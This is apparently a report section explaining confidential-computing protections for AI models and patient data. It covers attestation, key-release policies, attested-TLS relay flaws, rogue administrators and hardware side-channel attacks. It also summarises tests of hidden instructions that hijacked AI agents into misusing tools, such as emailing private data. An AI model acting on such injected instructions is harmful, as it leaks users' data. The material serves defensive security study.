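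The launch measurement often covers only the boot firmware, so the measuring has to continue as the machine starts. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one before running it. The firmware hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on. Each program adds its result to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ‖ H(next program))

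H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every program in the chain and their order. An altered kernel can't erase the evidence of the change, because the bootloader measured it before it ran, and returning the register to the expected value would require breaking the hash function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe these registers as part of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most computers. Confidential virtual machines use an emulated TPM or, on Intel processors, similar registers that the TDX module maintains.

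The chain covers only what an earlier program measured. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this limit in the company's own service, which runs Kubernetes inside confidential virtual machines. Kubernetes starts containers (packaged applications) after the virtual machine launches, so two workloads on one machine had the same attestation even though they ran different code. If the key service had checked only the launch measurement, either workload could have fetched the other's keys. The company now also identifies each workload by its container image and start-up options.

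For the same reason, attestation does not detect changes made after the measurement. If the image lets an engineer log in and replace a program, the measurement stays the same after the replacement.

A hash also means little to someone who doesn't know which program produced it. The developer knows the right value because it built the image, but the hospital needs a way to connect the hash to code that somebody has examined. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to audit the source code, and that the build be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, can then compile the published code and compare hashes. Without a reproducible build, specialists can compare the finished program with its source, which is harder.

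The code can be published without revealing the model, because the measured image is a general program that loads and runs models, and it fetches the encrypted weights later. The same image can run different models, so the hospital can't determine from the image's measurement alone which model is running.

### The signed report

Once the virtual machine is running, it requests a report from the hardware. AMD's version contains the launch measurement, the firmware versions, the debug setting, an identifier for the chip and a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The debug setting matters because the host can read the memory of a virtual machine launched in debug mode.

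The chip signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret unique to that chip and from the firmware version, so a server rolled back to old firmware can't sign as if it had the new version. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, trace the signature back to AMD's root key, which signs an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. Anyone who has AMD's published root certificates can check this chain offline, though they would miss any certificate that AMD had recently revoked. On Intel processors, a small Intel enclave signs the report, and Intel calls the result a quote.

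A signature shows where a report came from but not when it was made, so an attacker could save a good report and present it again after changing the machine. To prevent this, the party asking for the report sends a new random number, called a nonce, and the guest includes it in the 64-byte field. A saved report won't contain the new nonce, so the party that sent it can detect the reuse.

The CPU's report does not cover the GPU, which has its own signing key, certificates from NVIDIA and report. The GPU's report shows its firmware and whether confidential mode is on. The virtual machine's software can check this report, and the developer can confirm that it does because the CPU's report includes a measurement of that software. Alternatively, the developer's key service can require both reports.

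In either case, the driver must confirm that the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session is the one that signed the attestation report. Otherwise the host could attach an unprotected GPU and present a report from a genuine one elsewhere.

### Key release as a logical rule

A verifier is the service that checks a report against reference values, the list of measurements and firmware versions it accepts. Whoever controls that list has a good deal of power over the system. If the report passes, a key service hands over the decryption key. Writing K for the key to the developer's model weights, the rule is:

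Release K ⇔ S ∧ M ∧ F ∧ D ∧ N ∧ B

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failure is enough to withhold the key.

| Condition | It holds if | What an administrator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| S, signature | The signature is valid and its certificates lead to the chip maker | Run the right code outside a TEE and forge a report |
| M, measurement | The measurements match the reference values | Launch an altered image |
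| F, firmware version | The firmware is at least as new as the required version | Reinstall old firmware with a known flaw |
| D, debug setting | Debugging is off | Launch the right image in a mode that exposes its memory |
| N, freshness value | The report contains the nonce just sent | Replay an old report |
| B, channel binding | The report contains a hash of the public key that will protect K | Forward a genuine report along with their own public key |

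For the last condition, the virtual machine creates a pair of keys in its protected memory. It keeps the private key and puts a hash of the public key and the nonce in the report. The key service checks the hash by recomputing it, then encrypts K with the public key and sends the result. The host relays the encrypted key but can't decrypt it. A service that uses GPUs also makes equivalent checks on each GPU's report.

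### The developer and the hospital in NIST's four stages

Bartock and colleagues divide their prototype for NIST into four stages, numbered 0 to 3. The prototype uses Intel TDX on Microsoft's cloud. The developer in the hospital example could follow the same plan.

In Stage 0, the developer rents a virtual machine that can run as a TEE. The developer also encrypts the model, so the provider can store the file but cannot use it.

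Stage 1 sets up the verifier, which in the prototype is Intel Trust Authority, an online service run by the chip maker. In Stage 2, the developer sets up the relying party, which decides what to do with the verifier's findings. The relying party here is a key broker, and the developer gives it a policy containing the reference values. The key management system behind the broker holds the key and applies its own policy.

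Stage 3 releases the key:

1. The virtual machine creates a key pair, puts the public key in its request, and gets a quote from the hardware.
2. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and returns a signed token listing what it found.
3. The virtual machine sends the token to the broker and asks for the model's key.
4. The broker compares the token with its policy. If everything matches, it gets the key from the key management system and encrypts it for the virtual machine. It does this in two layers: a temporary key protects the model's key, and the virtual machine's public key protects the temporary one.
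5. The virtual machine undoes both layers with its private key and decrypts the model.

The prototype then runs a small diabetes model on invented patient data, returns "high-risk", and clears the decrypted model from memory. It has no GPU, so a developer running a large language model would have to add the GPU checks.

Now suppose the provider's administrator alters the image to copy patient notes and launches it on a genuine TDX server with current firmware and debugging off. The new report has a valid signature, the right nonce and the machine's own public key, so five of the six conditions hold. But the change has altered the image's hash, so condition M fails and the broker does not release the key. The server runs, but nobody can decrypt the model file on it. Editing the measurement in the report would invalidate the signature.

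The sample policy in NIST's draft would not catch altered software. It requires TDX but lists no measurement of the code. It also sets the option that enforces current firmware to "false", although the accompanying text says current firmware is required. If the policy were applied as written, the broker would approve altered software on any TDX machine, and only the key management system's separate policy could still block the release of keys. The sample is a demonstration, and the draft says elsewhere that a policy may require an approved version of the model and up-to-date firmware. But a developer who copied the sample would get a system that could pass attestation without any check of the code it was running.

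Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard the cloud provider's own key service as the most convenient option, even though its policy can be edited. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids that risk, but the developer must then write the attestation checks, which are difficult to get right. If the service runs inside a TEE, the key never leaves protected memory. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

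The hospital also has reason to check the machine, because the developer's policy protects the weights but might allow software that logs notes. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls it mutual attestation when the model's owner checks the TEE before releasing the key and the user checks it before sending data. The hospital can then encrypt its note with the public key in the report, so only that virtual machine can read it. Services more often use an encrypted connection, which is harder to tie to the report.

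### Tying the report to an encrypted connection

The hospital's software normally connects over TLS. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the two sides send each other new public values and use them to compute a shared secret. The server presents a certificate and signs the exchange to prove it owns the certificate's key. Both sides then derive the keys that encrypt the data. The certificate shows whose server it is and an attestation report shows what the server is running, but neither shows both.

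Attested TLS combines the two. In the version that Kolga and Albers describe, a program inside the TEE creates the server's TLS key pair at startup and puts a hash of the public key in the report. The hospital's software completes the handshake, fetches the report, and checks that the hash matches the key the server used. It sends no notes until this check succeeds. If the provider's load balancer completed the handshake with its own key instead, the hashes would differ and the hospital's software would disconnect.

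Small mistakes in the binding can undo this protection. GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023) records one in Constellation, a system for running Kubernetes in confidential virtual machines. Constellation tied the connection's key to a machine's TPM but not to the TPM's measurements. An insider at the cloud provider could therefore have added a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster. The developers fixed this in version 2.5.2.

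### Diversion to another machine

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found a more general problem by mathematically modelling two attested TLS protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software is at the other end but never checks whose server it is, so an attacker can redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

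The attacker gains little unless that other server's protection has failed. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a diversion attack requires control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world. An attacker who has extracted such a key from their own server can redirect the hospital's connection there and sign a report with the expected measurement, current firmware and the hospital's nonce. All six conditions then appear to hold, and the attacker can read the notes even if the hospital's actual provider has done nothing wrong.

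One defence is to check an ordinary certificate as well as the report, so that an outsider also has to impersonate the developer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the machine also prove which organisation it belongs to. It argues that diversion is a threat only if the connection ends up on a machine that someone can physically attack. This works if the named organisation keeps its data centres secure, so the hospital would again rely on the provider to some extent.

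### Seven bindings that do not prevent relaying

In a relay attack, the attacker uses a report from the genuine machine instead of forging one. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined this attack in a follow-up study, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*. Some accounts, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), conflate the two attacks, but the seven bindings and the CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) come from the work on relaying.

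The study covers systems that produce the report during the TLS handshake. It asks what the server should put in the report's free field to tie it to the connection, and uses ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols for possible attacks. The goal is that

Client(e, x) ∧ Server(e, y) → x = y

If the client accepts evidence e on a connection with key x, and the genuine server produced e on a connection with key y, then x and y must be the same key. The researchers test this at three levels. At level 1, the key is the shared secret from the start of the handshake. At level 2, it is the key that protects the client's last handshake message. At level 3, it is the key that encrypts the client's data, such as the hospital's notes. If the property holds at one level, it also holds at the lower levels.

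| No. | Value in the report | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random number from the client's opening TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, originally | None |
| 2 | Separate random number for attestation | – | None |
| 3 | "Early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message | – | 1 |
| 4 | Server's public key | – | None |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | – | 1 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification | None |
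| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 | A version of the IETF proposal | 1 |

None of the seven prevents relaying. With binding 1, the attack is simple. The hospital sends its random number to the attacker, who passes it to the genuine server, collects a valid report and returns it to the hospital. The report contains the right number, but the hospital's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine.

Bindings that include the server's public key are harder to defeat, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in Cocos AI, lists physical access and side-channel attacks among the ways to get the private key. Kolga and Albers say an ordinary memory bug in the server's software could also expose it to a remote attacker, and the TEE would not prevent this. In these systems, an attacker has to break something else before exploiting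 the flaw, and attestation then fails to reveal that earlier compromise.

Part of the difficulty is timing. The key that encrypts the hospital's notes depends on a transcript of the handshake, which includes the message containing the report. To bind the report to that key, the server would need the key before writing the report, but it can't compute the key until the report is written. According to IETF records of the researchers' work, level 3 may therefore be impossible if attestation happens only during the handshake. The researchers' own improved binding reaches level 2.

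### Affected systems and fixes

The CVE covers Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential data, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. It has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and no patch existed when it appeared in March 2026. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the problem and lists three other vulnerable systems: Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Contrast (confidential-container software from Edgeless Systems) and the consortium's prototype. Sardar has pointed out in a talk that Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the attack.

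*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) covers the response up to September. The consortium archived its prototype in July, and the main IETF proposal was withdrawn a day later. Privasys, another affected company, moved to a different design. The researchers judged that Meta's system and Contrast were still vulnerable.

The release rule can also fail in simpler ways. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept reports from AMD machines with the free field empty, which removes the channel binding. Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted image, though the measurement check is meant to stop such substitutions. Both companies rated these flaws as critical, a higher severity than they gave the relay attack.

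To fix this, the researchers prefer to attest after the handshake, when the final keys exist. The server then puts a value derived from that session in the report. An attacker who has stolen the server's TLS key can still impersonate it in a handshake, but the genuine machine won't produce a report for the attacker's session. The hospital has to wait until the check is complete before sending its notes. The same method lets a client ask for a new report during a long connection. The researchers have proposed this design to the IETF and are still analysing it formally.

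Even if the client fetches the report after the handshake, as in Kolga and Albers's standard design, a thief with the server's private key could reuse the report, because it contains only a hash of the server's long-lived public key. Kolga and Albers address this by keeping the private key in a more privileged part of the confidential virtual machine, so the server software can request signatures but can't read the key. Google offers this as a preview on AMD machines. An intruder who controls the server software could still request signatures while the intrusion lasted.

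Other fixes keep more of the existing software. *Beyond the Identity Crisis* (Oina and Miladinovic) reports that Cocos AI has moved to a level 2 binding. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, which attests the temporary value that the server contributes to each handshake and blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. TLSLatch needs no changes to the application or its TLS library.

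*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends releasing a secret to each attested machine first and then building the connection from that secret. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells such a system, but is right that the research breaks one way of using attestation, not the hardware's signature. The method stops a relay that has no access to the secret. It doesn't stop an attacker with a key extracted from a genuine chip, whose machine would pass attestation and receive the secret. Van Lare's claim that diversion is impossible, because an impostor could not pass attestation, doesn't hold in that case. The key service could accept only particular chips, identified by the numbers in their attestation reports, but it would first need a reliable list of which chips belong to the provider.

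## Administrators who keep power over attested systems

The developer's key service in the hospital example releases the model's key only to software on an approved list. If m is the measurement in the attestation report and R is the set of reference values, condition M of the release rule is

m ∈ R

The processor computes the measurement m, and the host is not supposed to be able to forge it. But R, the list of accepted measurements, is written by people and can be edited. An administrator who wants to run different software can add one value to R instead of attacking the processor.

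### Who controls each part

NVIDIA divides a confidential AI deployment among seven parties and lists what each controls and what it should not be able to access. The last column below shows who would fill each role in the hospital example.

| Party | Controls | Should not have | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the virtual machine's image, release policy for the model's key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs | Developer |
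| Data owner | Which data may enter, who may use the service, how long records are kept | Unencrypted weights or model keys | Hospital |
| Platform operator | Host, firmware updates, launching, network, storage | Unencrypted weights, model keys or memory in use | Cloud provider |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Start-up code, attestation client, measurement tools | Model keys, unless it runs the key service | Outside supplier or cloud provider |
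| Application developer | Prompt handling, authorisation, logging and retention code | Unencrypted weights or model keys | Developer |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-release policy | Administration of the host or virtual machine | Developer, or a service it chooses |
| End user | Prompts and files | Model internals or administrative control | Hospital staff |

Separating the roles works best when different organisations fill them. Here the developer builds the image, writes the logging code and probably decides which measurements the key service accepts. NVIDIA wants to keep operational logs from the model provider, but that assumes somebody else runs the application. NVIDIA also says that confidential computing does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider, an application that logs what it receives, or a compromised key-release administrator.

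The platform operator can still switch the service off, and a key administrator can do similar damage by deleting the key.

### A key administrator approves an image that logs prompts

Suppose the developer keeps the model's key in AWS's key management service and runs the inference software in a Nitro Enclave. (A large model would need a GPU server instead, but AWS offers similar attestation conditions for its ordinary virtual machines.) AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* explains how to write an image's hash into the key policy. Under that rule, the service allows decryption only if the request includes a signed attestation document containing the same hash.

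The approved image, A, summarises notes and keeps nothing. An administrator of the key prepares image B, which also copies every prompt to a storage bucket:

1. The administrator builds B, and the build tool prints its hash.
2. The administrator adds a statement to the key policy that allows decryption for B's hash.
3. The administrator, or a colleague who deploys software, launches B in place of A.
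4. B sends the key service a genuine attestation document and asks it to decrypt the model's key.

The request passes every check. The signature is valid because AWS's hypervisor produced the document. Trail of Bits reports that the service accepts documents up to five minutes old, and this one is new. The hash isn't all zeros, so the enclave isn't in debug mode. The hash also matches the policy, and the service encrypts its reply with B's public key. Every later request from B will pass the same way.

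AWS's logs record the policy change and the image hash in each request, so a colleague who compared the hashes with the list of official releases could discover B. The hospital sees neither record and would detect B only if its own software checked the attestation against a list that this administrator couldn't influence.

The administrator could also decrypt data without image B. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, key administrators cannot use the key to decrypt anything, but AWS warns that they can change the policy to give themselves that permission. Trail of Bits describes an insider who uses the key directly and leaves the enclave's code unchanged, so that it passes attestation. That would expose the weights and any saved notes encrypted with the same key. Image B is worse for the hospital because it also captures notes that arrive over an encrypted connection and that nobody meant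 to save.

Sometimes an administrator can bypass attestation without editing the key's policy. Trail of Bits shows a policy with two statements. One requires a particular image hash, and the other, left over from AWS's default, lets the account grant any use of the key through its ordinary access policies. Either statement is enough to allow decryption, so an employee with broad rights in the account could decrypt without attestation, even though the policy appears to require it.

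### Signed updates and locked policies

A rule that names one image has to change with every release. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes a more convenient rule, which names the certificate that signed the image and keeps working when the image changes. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a rule of this kind for SGX enclaves. With such a rule, the developer can let fewer people edit the key policy, but whoever controls the signing key can approve image B without changing the policy. *TrustMee* (2026) notes, about a similar choice in a verifier, that approving a signer means accepting any component the signer signs.

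The developer could instead lock the policy by denying everyone the right to change it. AWS normally checks that whoever creates a key can edit its policy later, so the developer would have to override that check. If the locked policy allows only one image, an updated version of the software can't get the key, even if the update fixes a security hole.

The lock is also weaker than it looks, because AWS Support can, on request, restore access to a key that nobody can manage any more. Trail of Bits does not know how AWS authenticates these requests, and doubts that AWS checks whether an enclave depends on the policy. Microsoft's key service has its own lock, an "immutable" option listed in *az keyvault key*.

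Neither lock would stop the developer from encrypting another copy of its weights under a new key with a looser policy. A lock is more useful for data that only the old key can open, such as records the hospital encrypted before uploading them.

### Code that the cloud provider supplies

The cloud provider often adds its own code to the image, which the discussion so far has assumed the developer builds alone. ANSSI criticised the results in October 2025.

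The first program to run in a confidential virtual machine is usually the provider's firmware. ANSSI found that customers often can't review this firmware or give it a certificate for checking the next program. The record of later boot steps typically goes into a virtual TPM, whose code customers can't review either. Some providers run the virtual TPM outside the confidential machine, next to the hypervisor, where ANSSI says customers could not trust it even if they had its source code. The checks also tend to stop once the operating system's kernel has started, before the application loads. ANSSI concluded that no cloud offering at the time let customers verify the full chain from firmware to application, and that a rogue administrator might use any of the gaps to insert code.

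The hardware records a hash of the provider's firmware, but the hash can't show that the firmware is safe if nobody outside the company can read the code.

The criticism of virtual TPMs applies to some clouds more than others. Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) explains that TDX machines on Microsoft Azure record their boot steps in a virtual TPM, while those on Google Cloud use TDX's own registers. Google still supplies the firmware for those machines.

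ANSSI also objects to "confidential services", such as a provider's database or key store that supposedly runs in enclaves or confidential virtual machines. The provider controls these services and shares them among customers, and no customer can meaningfully attest them. ANSSI accepts that the technology may add a layer of defence inside the provider, but advises customers to be as cautious with these services as with the ordinary versions.

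Finally, ANSSI criticizes "bring your own key", an arrangement in which the customer supplies a key for the provider's service to use. The customer still has to trust the provider to use the key only as agreed, although the name suggests that the customer keeps control. ANSSI suggests that a third party's hardware security module could check attestation reports itself before using a key, but ANSSI knew of no such product.

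The remaining option is for the customer to run the key service. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes, allows this in one of its modes. The customer's administrators, rather than the provider's, then decide on each key release. Outages also become more likely because, as ANSSI points out, the system stops if either company's infrastructure or the link between them fails.

### Independent verifiers

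An independent verifier checks reports in place of the company that rents out the server. The main example is Intel Trust Authority, the service in NIST's prototype. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that the service was generally available for Confidential Space, Google's environment for organisations that want to process data together without revealing it to each other or to Google.

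The verifier is independent of Google, but some of its reference values come from Google. Intel enforces Google's values for the Confidential Space image and the virtual machine's firmware by default. For Google's TDX machines more generally, Intel (2025) introduced an option that automatically updates the firmware values in customers' policies. This saves work and prevents outages after an update, but it also lets Google change those values without the customer doing anything.

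Customers can collect the reference values themselves from a machine they believe to be good. This will reveal later changes, but if the firmware was already bad when they collected the values, they will have recorded a bad value as correct. Intel adds that cloud providers don't supply reference values for the kernel, so customers who want to check its measurement have to collect them by hand.

In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) reviewed Google's integration with Intel for NCC Group, at Google's request. Unlike the Nitro reviews, theirs included hands-on testing. They found no major vulnerabilities and concluded that the integration removes the need for implicit trust in Google.

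Their own list of threats suggests that conclusion is too strong. A Google insider who could alter the stored reference values might get Intel's service to accept modified firmware. Google signs the values and Intel checks the signatures, but this does little to prevent the attack if the insider can get the altered values signed. A rogue Intel employee would also need an accomplice at Google. The customer's policy would still detect a substituted application, as long as the altered firmware reported it accurately.

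The customer can also undo the benefit by mistake. By default, Intel's service issues a signed token even when the evidence matches none of the customer's policies. The token shows which policies matched, but a key service that checks only for a valid signature would accept the wrong software. Customers can turn on an option to withhold the token in such cases. Pey and colleagues found a similar problem in the rules that customers write on AWS. A rule that omits one check would accept Confidential Space's debug image, which allows remote logins.

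Intel also lets customers audit its tokens. It runs the verifier in SGX enclaves and can supply evidence that the expected code produced a particular token. The evidence concerns the verifier's code, so it would not reveal that someone had put a bad value on the list.

### Reproducible builds, public logs and several approvers

Reproducible builds let outsiders confirm that an approved hash comes from published source code. They would expose image B if the administrator claimed it was built from A's source. They don't help if the developer publishes B's source and nobody notices the line that copies prompts, so somebody competent has to read every release. ANSSI wants providers to offer reproducible builds, or let customers build the components themselves, for everything from the firmware upwards. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on signed software and measured builds without unrestricted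 access to each other's source, and reserves source review and reproducible builds for high-assurance deployments. ANSSI's position is safer for the hospital, because an agreed hash doesn't show whether the software logs notes.

A public append-only log, or transparency log, makes it hard to approve software in secret. The developer publishes the measurement of every release, and the hospital's software sends notes only to machines whose measurements are in the log. Web browsers use a similar system, Certificate Transparency, to expose wrongly issued website certificates, and Apple keeps a log of the software for its AI servers.

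Such logs usually store their entries in a hash tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

Repeating this produces a single root hash that depends on every entry. To prove that a measurement is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. The hospital's software recomputes the root and compares it with the one the operator signed. Another short proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's entries unchanged, so the operator can't later delete B undetected.

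The administrator can still publish B's measurement and run B. The log preserves the evidence, but somebody has to look at the new entry, obtain the software and work out what it does. By then B may have copied thousands of notes. A dishonest operator might also show the hospital one log and everyone else another, so the people monitoring the log need to compare the root hashes they receive.

A log of the software also doesn't cover the key policy. Trail of Bits suggests public monitoring of key policies, which would alert users if AWS Support restored a default policy. However, it knows of no public append-only log of key policies that outsiders can verify.

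Requiring several approvers would stop the lone administrator in the example. Pey and colleagues recommend this requirement for changes to Google's reference values. But if all the approvers work for the developer, its managers can still tell them to approve a change. The developer could give the hospital a vote on each new image, but urgent security fixes would then have to wait for the hospital, which may not have anyone qualified to judge them.

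### Access rules inside measured code

Developers can also put the access rules inside the software that the hardware measures. For example, a developer could build an inference image that has no code for saving prompts and no setting to turn logging on. An administrator couldn't then start logging just by changing a setting, because adding the feature would change the measurement. This works only if the software doesn't read a logging option from an unmeasured file.

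Rules that change often don't belong in the image. If the image listed which doctors worked on which ward, every shift change would require a new image and a new reference value. Bodea, Misono and colleagues avoid this in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) by measuring the policies separately from the program that enforces them.

The Omega system runs many AI agents in one confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. It uses an AMD processor feature that divides the virtual machine into privilege levels. A small monitor has the highest level, the program that manages the agents has the next, and the agents have the lowest. To contact an outside tool or another agent, an agent must send a request to the managing program, which checks it against the policy and either forwards it or returns an error. The agent can't alter this check, even if a malicious document has hijacked its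 instructions.

A policy that limits an agent to one purchase from approved shops has this logical form:

Allow ⇔ (server ∈ approved servers) ∧ (function = buy_item) ∧ (number of purchases ≤ 1)

The company that supplies the agent writes a policy, and the user can send another with each request. After the task, Omega returns a signed report that covers the model, the agent, both policies, the user's input and the result. The hospital could attach its own policy and check afterwards that Omega had used it. If an administrator at the developer replaced that policy, the report would change.

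Measuring everything for each request would be slow. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega reuses these measurements and adds only the new input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

The researchers tested the policies on five kinds of attack that used hidden instructions meant to make an agent misuse its tools, for example by emailing private data to a stranger. Without policies, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind. With policies, none succeeded, although one kind required the user to confirm the action. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time the model needed to respond.

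Blocking the attacks did not fully restore the agents' usefulness. The best of the three models made the correct tool call for 99% of tasks under normal conditions, 71% when the hidden instructions were present, and 81% when the policies were also active. For the smallest model, the figures were 76%, 18% and 27%.

The 0% success rate is less impressive because the researchers wrote the policies for attacks they already knew about. More importantly, the prototype lacked the separation into privilege levels, and the tests ran without the measured boot process. The tests therefore show that the policies block the attacks when the checking program works properly, but not that the hardware protects that program from a compromised agent. Bodea and colleagues estimate that adding the separation would slow the agents by at most 0.03%. They also used a mathematical tool to prove that the attestation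 protocol works as intended, assuming the hardware's reports are sound. Omega does not defend against physical attacks, denial of service or side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing.

Omega also leaves the problem of R unsolved, since someone still has to decide which version of its software to accept. Attestation can confirm which policy was active, but not whether the policy was any good. For example, one policy printed in the paper is meant to limit guitar purchases, but it counts calls to "but_item" instead of "buy_item", so the count would stay at zero and the agent could buy without limit. The version the researchers tested evidently worked, but a signed report would also have confirmed the faulty version as the active policy if it had been running.

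## Attacks by hostile hosts and by people with physical access

Attestation depends on the processor to keep the host out of the guest's memory and to report accurately what it is running. If either function fails, an attacker may be able to read the hospital's notes even though every condition of the release rule appears to be met. Since 2024, researchers have made both functions fail in laboratory tests on server chips.

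The attacks differ mainly in the access they require. Some need only control of the hypervisor, which the provider's host administrators already have. Others require tampering with how the server starts, which a firmware administrator could do, or opening the server and adding a small circuit board, which a data-centre technician could do.

### Attacks from the hypervisor

A hypervisor has to interrupt its guests, and two attacks published in 2024 abused that power. *Heckler* showed that a hypervisor could change how programs inside a SEV-SNP or TDX guest behaved by sending the guest unexpected interrupts. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, used this to get past logins and gain root access (full administrator rights) inside the guest. *WeSee* abused another interrupt on SEV-SNP to steal a web server's encryption keys, change the guest's firewall rules and open a root command line.

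SC Media's *Novel Ahoi attacks could compromise confidential VMs* reports that AMD blamed Heckler on Linux's support for SEV-SNP, not on its own chips, and that the attack did not affect Microsoft Azure or AWS. If AMD was right, changing the guest's operating system could fix the vulnerability without new firmware.

StackWarp is an attack that exploits the processor itself. Many servers let one processor core run two threads at once on shared circuits. In *StackWarp*, published in January 2026, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found that a hypervisor using one thread could change an internal setting and shift the stack pointer of a guest on the other. The stack pointer is the register that tells a program where to find its working data and which instruction to return to. After the shift, the guest's program used the wrong data or continued from the wrong place.

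CISPA, the German research centre where the team works, lists attacks on OpenSSH (a remote-login program), sudo (which grants administrator rights) and RSA private keys. The attackers made the guest's own programs misbehave, so they did not have to decrypt the guest's memory.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10, or 4.6 on a newer version of the scale. The rating assumes a limited effect on the guest's integrity and none on its confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack on private keys. The score is also low because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. Lowering the score for that reason makes sense for ordinary software, but a confidential virtual machine is supposed to withstand a hostile host administrator.

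The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Skyfall, an attack that recovers data from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, part of the guest's saved state remains in the cache, and the hypervisor can recover it by measuring tiny differences in timing. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

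The researchers modified the guest to pause while the key was in its registers, which made the key easier to catch. A real victim wouldn't do that, but they say a hypervisor could use a known technique to run the guest in very small steps until the key appeared. In the hospital example, a stolen disk key would expose the developer's stored weights, and a later patch would not make the stolen copy useless. According to *SKYFALL*, the same weakness also exposes another protected area of memory and decrypted microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

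In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) attacked the connection between AMD's security processor and the main processor cores. Normally both read the same current contents of memory. A hostile hypervisor could configure the connection so that the security processor no longer picked up changes in the main processor's caches. The researchers used this mismatch to read and write freely inside a fully attested virtual machine. A valid attestation report at startup therefore did not guarantee that the isolation would hold afterwards.

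### What memory access patterns reveal

Other attacks observe how the guest uses memory, without breaking the encryption or access checks. TDXRay, a research tool for Intel TDX, combines four techniques to trace accesses to whole pages and to single cache lines, which are normally 64 bytes each.

How much memory access patterns reveal depends on the software. Multiplying a patient note by the weights of a simple model uses the same memory locations whatever the note contains. But before that, the inference software splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of words in a table, and the locations it reads can depend on the words. An attacker who traced those lookups precisely enough might reconstruct some of the text.

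AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that the techniques are already known and fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of attackers and attacks that the product is designed to withstand. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds the same way to attacks that use the processor's tools for sharing cache and memory bandwidth among guests.

AMD advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secrets. Developers of encryption software have followed this advice for years, but it is much harder to apply to a large inference program, where any line of code that handles the note could leak information about it.

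### Control of the firmware at boot

The security processor fills in SEV-SNP's reverse map table, the record of page ownership, while the server starts. The processor's instructions and data travel over Infinity Fabric, AMD's network between the parts of the chip and the memory. An attacker who can misdirect that traffic early enough may be able to leave the table incomplete.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have found several ways to interfere with this process. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the table on all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). *BreakFAST* (2026) caused the security processor to make privileged writes for the attacker.

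In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misrouted memory traffic so that the security processor wrongly treated the system as properly initialised. This let them read and change a guest's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack needs no physical access and succeeds every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* explains that the company's firmware did not check whether the routing was locked, and scores the flaw at 5.9 out of 10.

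Mior, made public in November 2026, is a separate flaw that also involves memory routing. According to *Mior* (2026), the attack sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls instead of main memory. The device returns the values the security processor expects, so startup finishes without an error even though part of the real table is never set up.

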